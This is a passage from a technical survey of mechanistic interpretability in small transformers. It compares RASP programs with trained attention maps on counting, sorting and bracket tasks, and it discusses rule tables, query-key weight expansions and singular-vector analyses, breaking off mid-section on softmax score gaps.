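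Models with the same number of layers and the same accuracy at the training length can also work differently. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to sort 16 distinct numbers, again writing them one at a time. The models learned to do this perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and the rest failed almost completely. In one set of 100 models that differed only in their random initial weights, 26 relied on the second layer. The models that relied on it could also sort longer sequences, and the others could not.

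### Removing layers and heads

To test how tight the predicted sizes were, Weiss and colleagues trained models with one layer fewer or one head fewer than the program needs. A third variant had one layer fewer but twice as many heads per layer, so that any loss would come from the missing layer and not from having fewer heads in total. They also doubled the width of the residual stream in this variant, to keep each head the same size. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, and "Histogram" is the version without BOS:

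| Task | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Most frequent | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

For reversal and double histogram, the RASP program predicts very well how large a transformer needs to be. The slides titled *Thinking Like Transformers* include a similar result for reversal, in which two layers reached 99.6% after 20 epochs and one layer reached only 39.6% after 50 epochs.

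These drops do not show that the full-sized models were running the programs. Double histogram has some of the largest drops in the table, but the attention maps of its full-sized models did not match the program. In an even simpler case, the histogram without BOS, the program uses two heads. Models with one head did worse, as expected from the program, but the attention maps of the two-head models did not match it either. Any algorithm that needs two heads would lead to the same drop, so the test supports the program's estimate of the resources required but does not show how the model uses them.

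The drops also depend on how well training went. On Dyck-2, models with one fewer layer averaged 98.8% accuracy, but those that also had twice the heads and twice the width averaged 94.1%. The wider models should be able to do anything the narrower ones can, because they could leave the extra heads and width unused. Their lower accuracy probably means training found worse solutions, and the same could be true of some other drops in the table.

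The range of training lengths also matters. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained one-layer models to reverse strings of "a"s and "b"s within a narrow range of lengths, such as 31 to 40. The models were perfect or nearly perfect within that range but failed on shorter and longer strings. They were sequence-to-sequence models, which have separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, so one of their layers is not equivalent to one encoder layer. Still, the result fits the RASP analysis, in which reversing strings of arbitrary length takes two layers. A model trained on only a few lengths may not need a general way to compute a string's length.

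### Training heads to follow a program

Three of the tasks without a match were double histogram, sort and most frequent. Weiss and colleagues tested whether a transformer could carry out the RASP programs for these tasks at all. They trained transformers on the usual output loss plus 100 times the mean squared error between the heads' attention maps and the predicted maps. If a selector marks one key out of 50 and the head spreads its attention evenly, the mean squared error for that row is 0.0196. The factor of 100 raises it to 1.96, which is close in scale to the output loss of a model that guesses evenly among 26 tokens (about 3.26).

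Weiss and colleagues trained one model per task for 250 epochs. All three learned the task, and their heatmaps resembled the selectors:

| Task | Best accuracy without map training | Accuracy with map training |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 99.58% | 99.9% |
| Sort | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| Most frequent | 95.99% | 99.9% |

The improvement on the most-frequent task is hard to interpret because the model also trained for two and a half times as long. Sorting got slightly worse, even though this model had an alphabet of 52 tokens instead of 100. Sorting accuracy is the share of output positions with the right token, so small differences can matter for whole sequences. If errors were independent, a model that was right at 99.0% of positions would sort a 50-token sequence without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

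The penalty pushes each head toward a predicted attention map, but the model still has to learn what information to move and how to use it. The high accuracies therefore show that a model can solve the task with the predicted maps, and that ordinary training can find the remaining weights once the maps are in place. They do not show that a model would learn these maps without the penalty, and the models trained without it learned different maps on all three tasks.

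Even with the penalty, the models had some freedom to depart from the programs. The most-frequent model had two heads in each of its three layers, but the program needs only one in the second layer and one in the third. Weiss and colleagues applied the penalty to one head in each of those layers and show heatmaps only for that head. The other two heads could attend to anything that helped the model answer correctly. The heatmaps don't show whether the model relied on these two heads, but removing them and measuring the accuracy again would.

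## Other attention patterns that solve the same task

On six of the eight tasks in the 2021 comparison, accurate models produced attention maps unlike those of the RASP programs. Each mismatch is evidence only that one model does not implement one particular program, and several programs can solve even a simple task.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives six RASP programs that each decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and check that the result runs from 1 to 10 (or from 10 to 1). The other two count occurrences to find duplicates, since ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no duplicates must include every number in that range. A model that counts would fail a comparison with any of the sorting programs, although another RASP program describes it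 exactly.

Sun and Toneva also developed a test of whether two models run the same algorithm. It doesn't require a candidate program, and it compares the models' internal vectors instead of their attention maps. They turned each program into 100 different transformers and scored pairs of models from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.43 between sorting models and 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

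### Two ways to count letters

The histogram with BOS was the only task on which the 2021 maps fully matched the program. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that even on this task, small changes to the architecture lead to different algorithms. Its models have one layer, one head and no positional information. Each model reads a string of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 symbols and outputs, for each token, how many times it occurs in the string.

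Behrens and colleagues varied the embedding size *d* (the width of the residual stream) and the hidden size *p* (the number of neurons in the feed-forward network's hidden layer), each from 1 to 128. They trained five models for each combination and identified two strategies.

Relation-based counting compares tokens inside the attention head, as the RASP program does. In their construction, a key scores 1 if it is BOS or holds the same token as the query, and 0 otherwise. For a token that occurs *k* times in a string of length *L*, the softmax gives BOS a weight of

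```
a = e / ((k + 1)e + (L - k))
```

where e is about 2.718. With *L* = 10, the weight is 0.19 for a token that occurs once, 0.17 for one that occurs twice and 0.09 for one that fills the whole string. Each count has its own weight, so a single hidden neuron that measures the BOS component of the head's output is enough.

Inventory-based counting needs no comparison in the head. Every position attends equally to the whole string and receives the share of each symbol, and the feed-forward network picks out the share that belongs to the current token. For an alphabet of two letters, a RASP version would be:

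```
share_a = aggregate(select_all, 1 if tokens=="a" else 0);
share_b = aggregate(select_all, 1 if tokens=="b" else 0);
count   = length * (share_a if tokens=="a" else share_b);
```

On "aab", the shares are 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b", so the counts are [2, 2, 1]. The one-layer sorting models of 2021 probably gathered letter counts in a similar way.

The feed-forward network selects the current token's share using one hidden neuron per symbol. Each neuron takes the share of its symbol, adds 1 if the current token is that symbol, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. At the first "a" of "aab", the neuron for "a" computes 2/3 + 1 - 1 = 2/3. The neuron for "b" computes 1/3 - 1, which becomes zero. Multiplying 2/3 by the length gives 2. Using the uniform map therefore requires a hidden layer about as large as the alphabet.

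Behrens and colleagues prove that perfect solutions exist at the following sizes, where *T* is the number of symbols. The row for fixed weights describes a layer that learns one table of weights and applies it to every input.

| Attention | Strategy | Hidden size *p* | Embedding size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with BOS | relation-based | 1 | *T* |
| Softmax, no BOS | inventory-based | *T* | *T* |
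| Fixed weights | inventory-based | *T* | *T* |
| No softmax, no BOS | relation-based | 1 | *T* |

These sizes are sufficient, but not always necessary. With *d* at least *T*, every symbol can have a vector at right angles to all the others, so their contributions don't mix. In a narrower model the vectors must overlap, which adds noise to the counts. Since counts are whole numbers, the model can still get them right despite some noise. Softmax can also reduce the noise by exaggerating the difference between equal and similar tokens. For both softmax models in the table, Behrens and colleagues construct solutions with *d* as low as log₂(*T* + 1), rounded up, plus 2. These constructions need sharper attention as strings get longer, so they may not be achievable with limited numerical precision.

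A trained model can also use relation-based counting without matching the RASP selector. The best model with BOS and only two hidden neurons was 99.9% accurate, and its attention weight on BOS varied with the count. But its other attention weights were low between equal tokens and high between different ones, the reverse of `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`.

Replacing == with != in the program shows why this works. On "§aab", each "a" selects § and "b", with a weight of 1/2 on each. Then 1/x - 1 gives 1, the number of letters that differ from "a", and subtracting this from the length gives the correct count, 2. The "b" selects § and both "a"s, which gives 3 - 2 = 1. This program has to know the length, which is fixed here because every string in these experiments had ten tokens. A researcher who tested only the == selector would record a mismatch and might wrongly conclude that the head does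 not compare tokens.

### A same-token map that cannot deliver the count

The softmax model without BOS presents the opposite danger. Its weights are higher between equal tokens than between different ones, so its map resembles `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`. But if the head carried out this selector exactly, its output would contain no information about the count. The first "a" of "aab" would average two copies of the vector for "a", the first "a" of "aaa" would average three, and both averages would equal the vector for "a". In RASP terms, aggregating `tokens` with this selector returns `tokens`.

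Changing the value vectors doesn't help. Without positional information, equal tokens have equal values, and any component that all tokens share keeps the same size after averaging because the weights sum to 1. A BOS token solves the problem by adding one key that is always present and never counted.

The model can still count because its head departs from the selector. In the construction of Behrens and colleagues, equal tokens score 1 and different tokens 0, so the total weight on tokens equal to the query is

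```
k·e / (k·e + L - k)
```

With *L* = 10, this is 0.23 for a count of 1, 0.40 for a count of 2 and 1 for a count of 10. It varies only because some weight goes to tokens that differ from the current one, where the selector predicts zero. To read this value, the feed-forward network must separate the current token's component from the rest, which takes one neuron per symbol. The model is doing inventory-based counting, although the head looks relation-based.

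The trained models support this account. Without BOS, the softmax models came close to perfect accuracy only when the hidden layer was about as large as the alphabet. One with 32 hidden neurons and an embedding size of 32 reached 99.47%. When Behrens and colleagues removed the softmax, so that the attention weights no longer had to sum to 1, a single hidden neuron was enough even without BOS.

They also tested the feed-forward networks separately by feeding them artificial mixtures of token vectors. In the relation-based model with BOS, the predicted count followed the amount of BOS in the mixture, while in the inventory-based models it depended mainly on the amount of the current token. A test like this can distinguish the two strategies when the attention map is not enough to do so.

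Either strategy would work in a model with a BOS token and at least 32 hidden neurons, and Behrens and colleagues could not determine which one the trained models used. The feed-forward weights showed signs of both, so a model may combine them.

Inventory-based counting might also explain the 2021 histogram models without BOS, which were accurate but did not match their program. Their residual stream had 256 dimensions, ample for 26 letters. Their input strings varied in length, unlike those of Behrens and colleagues, so they would have needed the length as well as each letter's share of the string, because "ab" and "aabb" have the same shares but different counts. One head could have collected the shares while the other found the length, but Weiss and colleagues did not test this.

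### Brackets of one type

Wen and colleagues make the broadest case against reading algorithms from attention maps, using strings of nested brackets. They prove that a transformer can generate such strings with completely uniform attention, and conclude that maps need not reflect the structure of the task. For one type of bracket, though, a uniform map is what a natural RASP program predicts:

```
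before  = select(indices, indices, <=);
balance = aggregate(before, 1 if tokens=="(" else -1);
failed  = aggregate(before, 1 if balance < 0 else 0);
```

The s-op `balance` is positive when there have been more opening than closing brackets so far, zero when the numbers are equal and negative when there have been more closing brackets. `failed` is positive from the first position where `balance` is negative onwards. On "())(", `balance` is [1, 0, -1/3, 0] and `failed` is [0, 0, 1/3, 1/4]. `balance` returns to zero at the last position, but `failed` stays positive because the third bracket closed nothing. Both heads should spread their weight equally over the current position and everything before it, which is uniform attention in a model with a causal mask.

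The program is standard. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) builds a transformer for this task with uniform attention under a causal mask and notes that trained models learn to simulate the algorithm. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses the task as an example for C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting earlier positions. Huang and colleagues extracted a program with uniform attention from a model trained on brackets of one type nested up to four deep.

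Whether a uniform attention map is interpretable depends on the candidate program. The map shows no structure to someone who expects each closing bracket to attend to its partner, but it matches a program that counts brackets. This match is weak evidence, because every program that averages over the whole visible input gives the same map. Some accurate models, such as the 2021 models for Dyck-1, also did not match their program.

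### Brackets of several types

When there are several types of bracket, counting each type is not enough to check that they nest properly. The string "([)]" has one opening and one closing bracket of each type, but the brackets cross. *Thinking Like Transformers* describes a language, Shuffle-Dyck, in which each type only has to balance separately, so this string is correct. To check nesting, the model must also determine the type of the last unmatched opening bracket, since only that type can close next.

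The usual program looks up the matching bracket. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) gives a version that first counts brackets to find the nesting depth at each position, then finds the nearest earlier bracket at the same depth and checks that the types agree. The program predicts a uniform attention map for the counting step and a map with all of each row's weight on one key for the lookup step. Wen and colleagues call the second pattern stack-like, after the data structure programmers use to match brackets, and ask whether a model needs it.

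They prove that it does not. Their theorem concerns two-layer models in which the first layer reports only the type and depth of each bracket. Such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if its second head satisfies a balance condition. For any matching pair of brackets, the difference between their attention scores must be the same whichever closing bracket is the query:

```
(e_open - e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q1 - e_q2) = 0
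```

Here e_open and e_close are the first layer's outputs for the matching pair, and e_q1 and e_q2 are its outputs for any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open.

Matched brackets can cancel if the difference between their attention scores is constant, because the softmax then always gives them weights in the same ratio. For example, if an opening bracket always gets three times the weight of its partner, and the partner's value vector is three times as long and points the opposite way, the pair adds nothing to the head's output. Only unmatched brackets then contribute.

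The condition is necessary because adding matched pairs to an input should not affect which bracket can close next. If each pair left a remainder in the head's output, the remainders from enough pairs would swamp everything else when the model rescaled that output to a fixed length, and the type of the last unmatched bracket would be lost. The proof of necessity assumes that every bracket has a nonzero value after centring. Wen and colleagues also show that the condition is sufficient for models with suitable first-layer outputs and a large enough feed-forward network. For nearly optimal models trained on strings of length *N*, they prove an approximate version in which the remainder from one pair, relative to the size of the head's output on a short reference input, is at most a constant divided by *N*.

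Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all the scores are equal. The first layer can find the depth by counting, and the value vectors in the second layer can hold a separate counter for each combination of bracket type and depth. In "([]", the "(" adds 1 to the counter for round brackets at depth 1. The "[" adds 1 to the counter for square brackets at depth 2, and the "]" subtracts 1 from that same counter. Only the round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be ")". A RASP program could do the same with one `aggregate` per counter, all using the selector `before`.

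The construction needs a start token, because without one the averages for "(" and "((" would be identical. It also needs a limit on the nesting depth, since each extra level requires another counter for every type. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention in both layers to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, its accuracy exceeded 99%.

So even with several bracket types, uniform attention corresponds to a RASP program, although not the one most people would write first. This weakens the claim that the map is uninterpretable, but not the claim that the map alone fails to identify the algorithm. The balance condition also permits many maps that are neither uniform nor stack-like.

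### What training produces on brackets

Ordinary training does produce such maps. Wen and colleagues trained each architecture from 40 random initialisations, on two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer maps were not stack-like. On the input "]](((())))", the average squared distance between maps from different seeds was 2.20 to 2.27, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

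When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the distance fell to 0.24, so much of the variation seems to come from differences in that output. But the constraint did not make the maps stack-like, and changing the code or the learning rate produced different patterns again.

The distance between trained models can exceed the random baseline. Random rows spread their weight over many keys, so they are closer to each other than rows that each concentrate on a different key. On unfinished bracket strings, the average distance between models was 11.92 with positional information and 14.51 without, because some models attended mainly to the current position and others to the start of the string.

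The average distance also differed between layers. In another experiment, with a slightly modified architecture, it was 0.05 in the first layer and 7.72 in the second, with a random baseline of 3.33. In three-layer models, first-layer attention was close to uniform, as expected if the model begins by computing depth. One part of a candidate program can therefore match consistently across seeds while another does not.

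Other bracket models do show the stack-like pattern. In their work on simplified models, Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The first head attended broadly, with extra weight on the first token, and the second attended mostly to the last unmatched opening bracket. The size of the task may explain the difference. A separate counter for each combination of type and depth would require 200 counters, but the residual stream was only 32 numbers wide. The models of Wen and colleagues needed eight counters and had a residual stream 50 numbers wide. Neither paper tests this explanation.

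The balance condition also suggests a test that does not depend on the map. Adding matched brackets before an input should not change the model's predictions. Wen and colleagues penalized any such change during training. In models trained on strings shorter than 28 brackets, the penalty improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500.

Some orderly attention patterns had nothing to do with the task. A one-layer model trained to copy its input was over 90% accurate, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. Copying requires no attention, because the residual stream at each position already contains the right token.

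### Heads that must be exact selectors

Some of these mismatches involve graded attention weights, so models might find the expected programs if every head had to be an exact selector. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained models with this constraint in *Learning Transformer Programs*.

Each ordinary head in their models reads one named variable for the keys, one for the queries and one for the values. It learns a table that pairs every query value with a single key value. The head then puts all its weight on the closest matching key, or on BOS if there is none. Other heads count matches, as `selector_width` does. During training, the model samples these discrete choices from probabilities that gradually sharpen. An automatic procedure then converts the trained model into a Python program that behaves identically.

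The researchers trained these models on small versions of the 2021 tasks, with strings of at most eight tokens for sorting. The best sorting model was 99.83% accurate but used three layers with eight heads each, whereas the RASP program needs two layers with one head each. The best reversal model was the same size, although the RASP program for reversal also needs only two heads.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen converted a smaller sorting model, with two layers of four heads and over 99% accuracy, into a Python program of about 300 lines. They found that it combines many rules of thumb. One first-layer head selects a 1 if the query is near the start of the string and a 4 if it is further along. If the string contains a 1, the model becomes more likely to output 1 at position 1 or 2, and if it contains a 4, the model becomes more likely to output 4 at positions 3 to 6. The RASP program instead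 computes each token's exact place in the output.

Every ordinary head in this model matches a selector perfectly, but the selectors belong to a different algorithm from the RASP program's, so graded attention cannot explain the difference. The restrictions on the heads may partly explain it, since an ordinary head can pair a token with only one other value, while the RASP program selects all smaller tokens at once. The short strings also help the learned algorithm, because a few rules about likely positions work well when there are only eight places to fill.

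Friedman, Wettig and Chen mainly blame the training process. For many of the tasks, they could write a perfect program within the same restrictions, but training did not produce one. The learned programs were also less accurate on longer strings and larger alphabets. In the hardest setting, their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below that of standard transformers.

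## Finding the matching rule behind a map

Because different selectors can agree on one input, a single attention map doesn't identify the matching rule behind it. These two selectors, for example, produce the same map on "abab":

```
earlier_copy = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <);
two_back     = select(indices, indices - 2, ==);
```

The first marks earlier positions that hold the same token, and the second marks the position two places to the left. On "abab" both leave the first two rows empty, and both connect the second "a" to the first "a" and the second "b" to the first "b". Reordering the letters separates them:

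| Query position | `earlier_copy` on "abab" | `two_back` on "abab" | `earlier_copy` on "abba" | `two_back` on "abba" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | key 0 | key 0 | key 1 | key 0 |
| 3 | key 1 | key 1 | key 0 | key 1 |

The longer string "ababab" also distinguishes the two rules. For the last "a", `earlier_copy` predicts a weight of 1/2 on each of the two earlier copies, while `two_back` predicts all the weight on the nearer one.

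*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) used scrambled inputs in this way to test models that count from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, such a model should write 2, 3, 4, 5. It could get each number by adding 1 to the last one or by adding the number of steps taken to the starting number, so correct answers don't show which rule it uses. When random numbers replaced the count, the models almost always added 1 to the latest number, whatever came before it. They were less reliable at stopping. Some stopped too early, and those trained on short sequences sometimes missed the end of long ones. The experiment tested only the models' outputs, but the same inputs could show whether a head selects keys by position or by value.

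### Tabulating attention by value

A matching rule depends only on one query value and one key value. To look for a head's rule, a researcher can therefore take its maps on many inputs and choose two candidate variables, one for the queries and one for the keys. The researcher then groups all pairs of positions by their two values and averages the attention weight in each group. The result is a rule table with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. When both variables are the token, a head that attends to equal tokens has high values on the table's diagonal.

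The inputs have to break the link between the candidate variables. Take the six strings that contain two "a"s and two "b"s, and consider only the last position in each. For heads that follow the two selectors exactly, the average weights per key are:

| Head follows | Same token | Different token | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `earlier_copy` | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| `two_back` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

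Each head has a sharp pattern for the variable it uses and a flat one for the other. On "abab" alone, both heads would seem to have sharp patterns for both variables.

The candidates should include values that earlier layers could have computed. In the RASP sorting program, for example, position 2 attends to the "c" in "cab" because two tokens come before it in sorted order. Changing the "a" to a "d" gives "cdb", where only "b" comes before "c" in sorted order, so position 1 should attend to the "c" instead. The "c" itself has not changed or moved, so if the attention on it shifts as predicted, the head must be using something that depends on the rest of the string.

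Averages of attention weights have a drawback, because the weights in a row compete. A head that follows `earlier_copy` gives a single earlier copy a weight of 1, but gives each of four copies only 1/4. The average in the table then depends on how often letters repeat in the test strings. The ratio of two weights in the same row avoids this:

```
ln(A[i][j] / A[i][m]) = score(i, j) - score(i, m)
```

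The softmax denominators cancel, leaving the difference between the two scores. If the candidate variables are correct, this difference should depend only on the values at the three positions. The difference can't be computed when a weight is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

### Contrast pairs in language models

In ordinary text, two matching rules may agree almost all the time. Suppose a prompt lists objects and boxes ("the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z") and then asks which box the jam is in. A head could match the word "jam", or it could look for the second box because the jam came second. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) separated these rules in the language models Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

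Their prompts each contained nine objects and nine boxes. To isolate order, they always asked about the same object but shuffled the list, so that only its place varied. To isolate the word, they copied each prompt and replaced the object in question, for instance "jam" with "pen", without changing its place. For each variable they then compared keys that matched the query with keys that did not:

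```
ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching keys - average of q kᵀ over non-matching keys
```

Here q and k are the head's query and key vectors, and q kᵀ is the matrix of products between their components. Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels. A singular value decomposition then writes ΔC as a sum of terms, each pairing one direction in query space with one in key space. The number of terms needed to capture 99% of ΔC's squared size estimates how many dimensions the variable occupies. Order usually occupied two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten.

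The researchers checked that these directions affect attention by swapping parts of the key vectors between the correct box and another box. Swapping only the order part or only the word part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. These heads therefore match on both variables, and a candidate program that used only one would describe them incompletely.

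When tested on small heads trained with known variables, the method found the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough for both variables. When the head had too few, it packed the two variables into shared dimensions and the estimates were wrong. In the language models, the method left part of the attention score unexplained. Like a rule table, the method can find only the variables that someone thought to vary.

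### Reading the rule from the weights

The model's weights give a rule table directly, without any test inputs. In the first layer, the vector at position *i* is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Let E be the matrix with one column per token and P the matrix with one column per position. Let t_i be a list of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for the token at *i*, and let p_i do the same for the position. Then x_i = E t_i + P p_i, and the score expands into four terms (leaving out the division by √d):

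```
score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E) t_j      query token,    key token
            + t_iᵀ (Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P) p_j      query token,    key position
            + p_iᵀ (Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E) t_j      query position, key token
            + p_iᵀ (Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P) p_j      query position, key position
```

Since t_i and t_j each contain a single 1, the first term selects one cell of the matrix in brackets. That cell is the amount the head adds to the score for this pair of query and key tokens, on any input. A head that attends to equal tokens has large values on the diagonal of the token–token matrix. For `two_back`, the large values are in the position–position matrix, two cells to the left of the diagonal.

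Only differences within a row affect the attention weights. Adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax cancels a shift shared by all keys. A column of high scores does have an effect, because it raises one key's weight for every query.

Layer normalization complicates this expansion. Before a head in a GPT-2-style model reads a vector, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales the result. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the same two tokens could add different amounts to the score at different positions. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed scale can replace the division with almost no change in the model's behaviour. Normalization then becomes an ordinary matrix, which they multiply into W_Q and W_K.

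The assumption held for all their models that solved algorithmic tasks at lengths beyond those in training. It failed for a model of brackets nested up to three deep, although that model was perfectly accurate on strings up to 150 tokens long. The failure means only that the method could not extract a rule from this model, which may still use a simple one.

With the assumption in place, each of the four terms becomes a selector in D-RASP:

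```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
```

The argument `op` contains the rule table. D-RASP has a number for each pair of values, where ordinary RASP has a true-or-false condition. The program needs two `aggregate` lines because the head moves information about both tokens and positions. Huang and colleagues also allow selectors that depend only on the key, for columns that every query attends to.

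### Why later layers have more terms

After a first layer with one head, the residual stream contains five variables: the token, the position, the tokens the head collected, the positions it collected, and the output of the feed-forward network. A head in the second layer can match each of these with itself or any other, which gives 25 terms instead of the first layer's four.

The number of terms grows very fast with more heads. Huang and colleagues give a formula for the size of the full program. For a model with four layers of four heads, with each feed-forward network split into separate operations for its inputs, the formula implies 4 terms per head in the first layer, 400 in the second, 40,000 in the third and 4 million in the fourth. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines. Pruning left a program of three lines for a model of this size that finds the most frequent letter in a string.

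The later tables can still have tokens as rows and columns. Suppose a second-layer head compares the current token with the tokens that a first-layer head collected at each key position. Those tokens have passed through the first head's value and output matrices, so the table becomes

```
Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (W_O W_V) E
```

where W_O and W_V belong to the first head and W_Q and W_K to the second. Feed-forward networks are harder to handle because no single matrix describes them. Huang and colleagues try to replace each one with a simple known function, such as keeping only the largest entry. If none fits, they examine which inputs to the network lead to high attention scores.

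### Rules found in trained models

The clearest rules come from a model that copies strings in which no token repeats. It has two layers with one head each. Given 14, 23, 6 and 9 followed by a separator, it writes the same four numbers again. The extracted selectors, slightly simplified, are:

```
s1 = select(q=pos,   k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1,  op=(k==q))
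a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
```

The first head attends to the previous position, so `a1` holds the previous token. The second attends to the position whose previous token equals the current one. After the model writes 23, the second head attends to the position after the original 23, which holds 6, and the model writes 6. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head. Zhou and colleagues had written a similar routine by hand in their version of RASP and used it to explain why transformers can copy such strings at new lengths.

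The second head's extracted rule compares tokens and does not use the distance between them, but the head's map alone would suggest a different rule. When the model copies *n* tokens, the next token to write is always *n* positions back. On strings of a single length, the map therefore looks exactly like a fixed step to the left, just as "abab" looked like two steps back.

In a harder copying task, where single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not, the matching rule changed during training. At step 3,300, the second-layer head added two selectors, one for each token of the current pair. In the final model, a feed-forward network first combined three consecutive tokens into one variable, and a single selector compared those combinations. Both versions direct a query to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the pair, so their ideal attention maps would be the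 same.

The model that sorts by attending to the next larger number has only one selector, and its rule is graded. In the token–token table, values are highest where the key is slightly larger than the query and fall as the key gets larger. With 10, 15, 4 and 9 as input, the query 4 gives its highest score to 9 and lower scores to 10 and 15. The condition "key larger than query" would select all three equally. Ordinary RASP cannot express "the next larger number in this list" as a matching rule, because that depends on the other numbers in the list. The graded table instead ranks the possible keys in advance, and the softmax gives the most weight to the best one present. If no larger number is present, the scores are nearly equal and attention spreads out, which causes the feed-forward network to end the list.

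The uniform-attention program for brackets nested up to four deep has no selector, but models for other depths gave different results. At depth 2, the token–token table gives opening and closing brackets different weights, so the head collects weighted counts. Later operations compensate for the difference, and the program matched the model on all test strings of up to 150 tokens. At depth 12, one head averages evenly, while another combines three selectors that favour the BOS token and weight the two brackets unequally. Of these three models, only the depth-4 one fits the uniform attention expected from the counting program.

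Some of these rules are simpler than the weights they came from, because Huang and colleagues replace a learned table with an idealised one, such as `k==q`, if the program still matches the model well enough. This worked for 34% of the selectors in their published programs. The others, including the one for sorting, remained tables of numbers that a person has to interpret.

To see whether training finds the same rules each time, Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task from different random seeds. They compared the tables of models whose pruned programs had the same structure. The average correlation was 0.96 for sorting, 0.94 for copying without repeats and 0.67 for copying in reverse. These averages also include the tables that turn variables into output tokens and exclude pairs of models with different structures, so they overstate the overall agreement.

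### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

This approach is difficult to apply to language models. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so its token–token table has 2.5 billion cells, and nobody has a complete list of the variables in its later layers. An alternative is to decompose the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K itself and look for the variables in the result:

```
score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)
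```

Each term multiplies the query position's component along one direction, u_k, by the key position's component along another, v_k, and scales the product by the singular value σ_k. If these directions coincided with the directions in which the model represents particular properties (its features), each term would correspond to a simple matching rule.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this happens. They trained a small model in which they could observe the features, and rewarded its head for attending when one feature was present at the query and another at the key. After training, the head's matrix had a single large term, whose two directions matched the two features. In a larger run with 20 pairs of features, all 20 matched. They prove that the match is exact for one pair if the model's features are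 spread evenly in all directions. When the features were about as unevenly spread as the most uneven in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

The features in real language models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends because of a few features, a few terms should account for most of the difference between the attended key's score and the average of the others. They examined heads that earlier work had linked to a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct person's name. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough, and most GPT-2 heads also needed only a few. In Pythia, a few terms were no longer enough when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values alone do not explain the result. The most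 important terms often had some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only the terms with the largest singular values could discard the rule.

This evidence is indirect. The sum should be short if the singular vectors align with features, but a short sum doesn't identify the features or confirm that each direction represents only one. Lee and colleagues found a word-identity variable that occupied nine or ten dimensions, so a single singular vector could capture only part of it. Franco and colleagues also leave open what happens in general when a head has more features to match than dimensions, although most singular vectors still aligned in their small model.

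The singular vectors of a head that implements `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` might not reveal the rule. If the token embeddings are at right angles and equally long, and the head matches every token equally strongly, all the relevant singular values are equal. The decomposition is then not unique, and the directions it returns may be arbitrary mixtures of tokens. The token–token table would still show the rule clearly on its diagonal. The run with 20 pairs avoided equal singular values because each pair had a different target strength.

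## Graded attention against all-or-nothing selectors

A RASP selector either selects a key or doesn't, while a softmax head gives every visible key some weight. Even a head that has learned exactly the right matching rule therefore only approximates the predicted map. How close it comes depends on input length and on the score gap, the difference between the pre-softmax scores of selected and unselected keys.

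### The score gap

Suppose a row has *n* visible keys and the selector marks *m* of them. Let every selected key score 0 and every unselected key score -*g*, so that the gap is *g*. (Only differences between scores matter.) The exponentials are 1 and e^-g, and the selected keys together get

```
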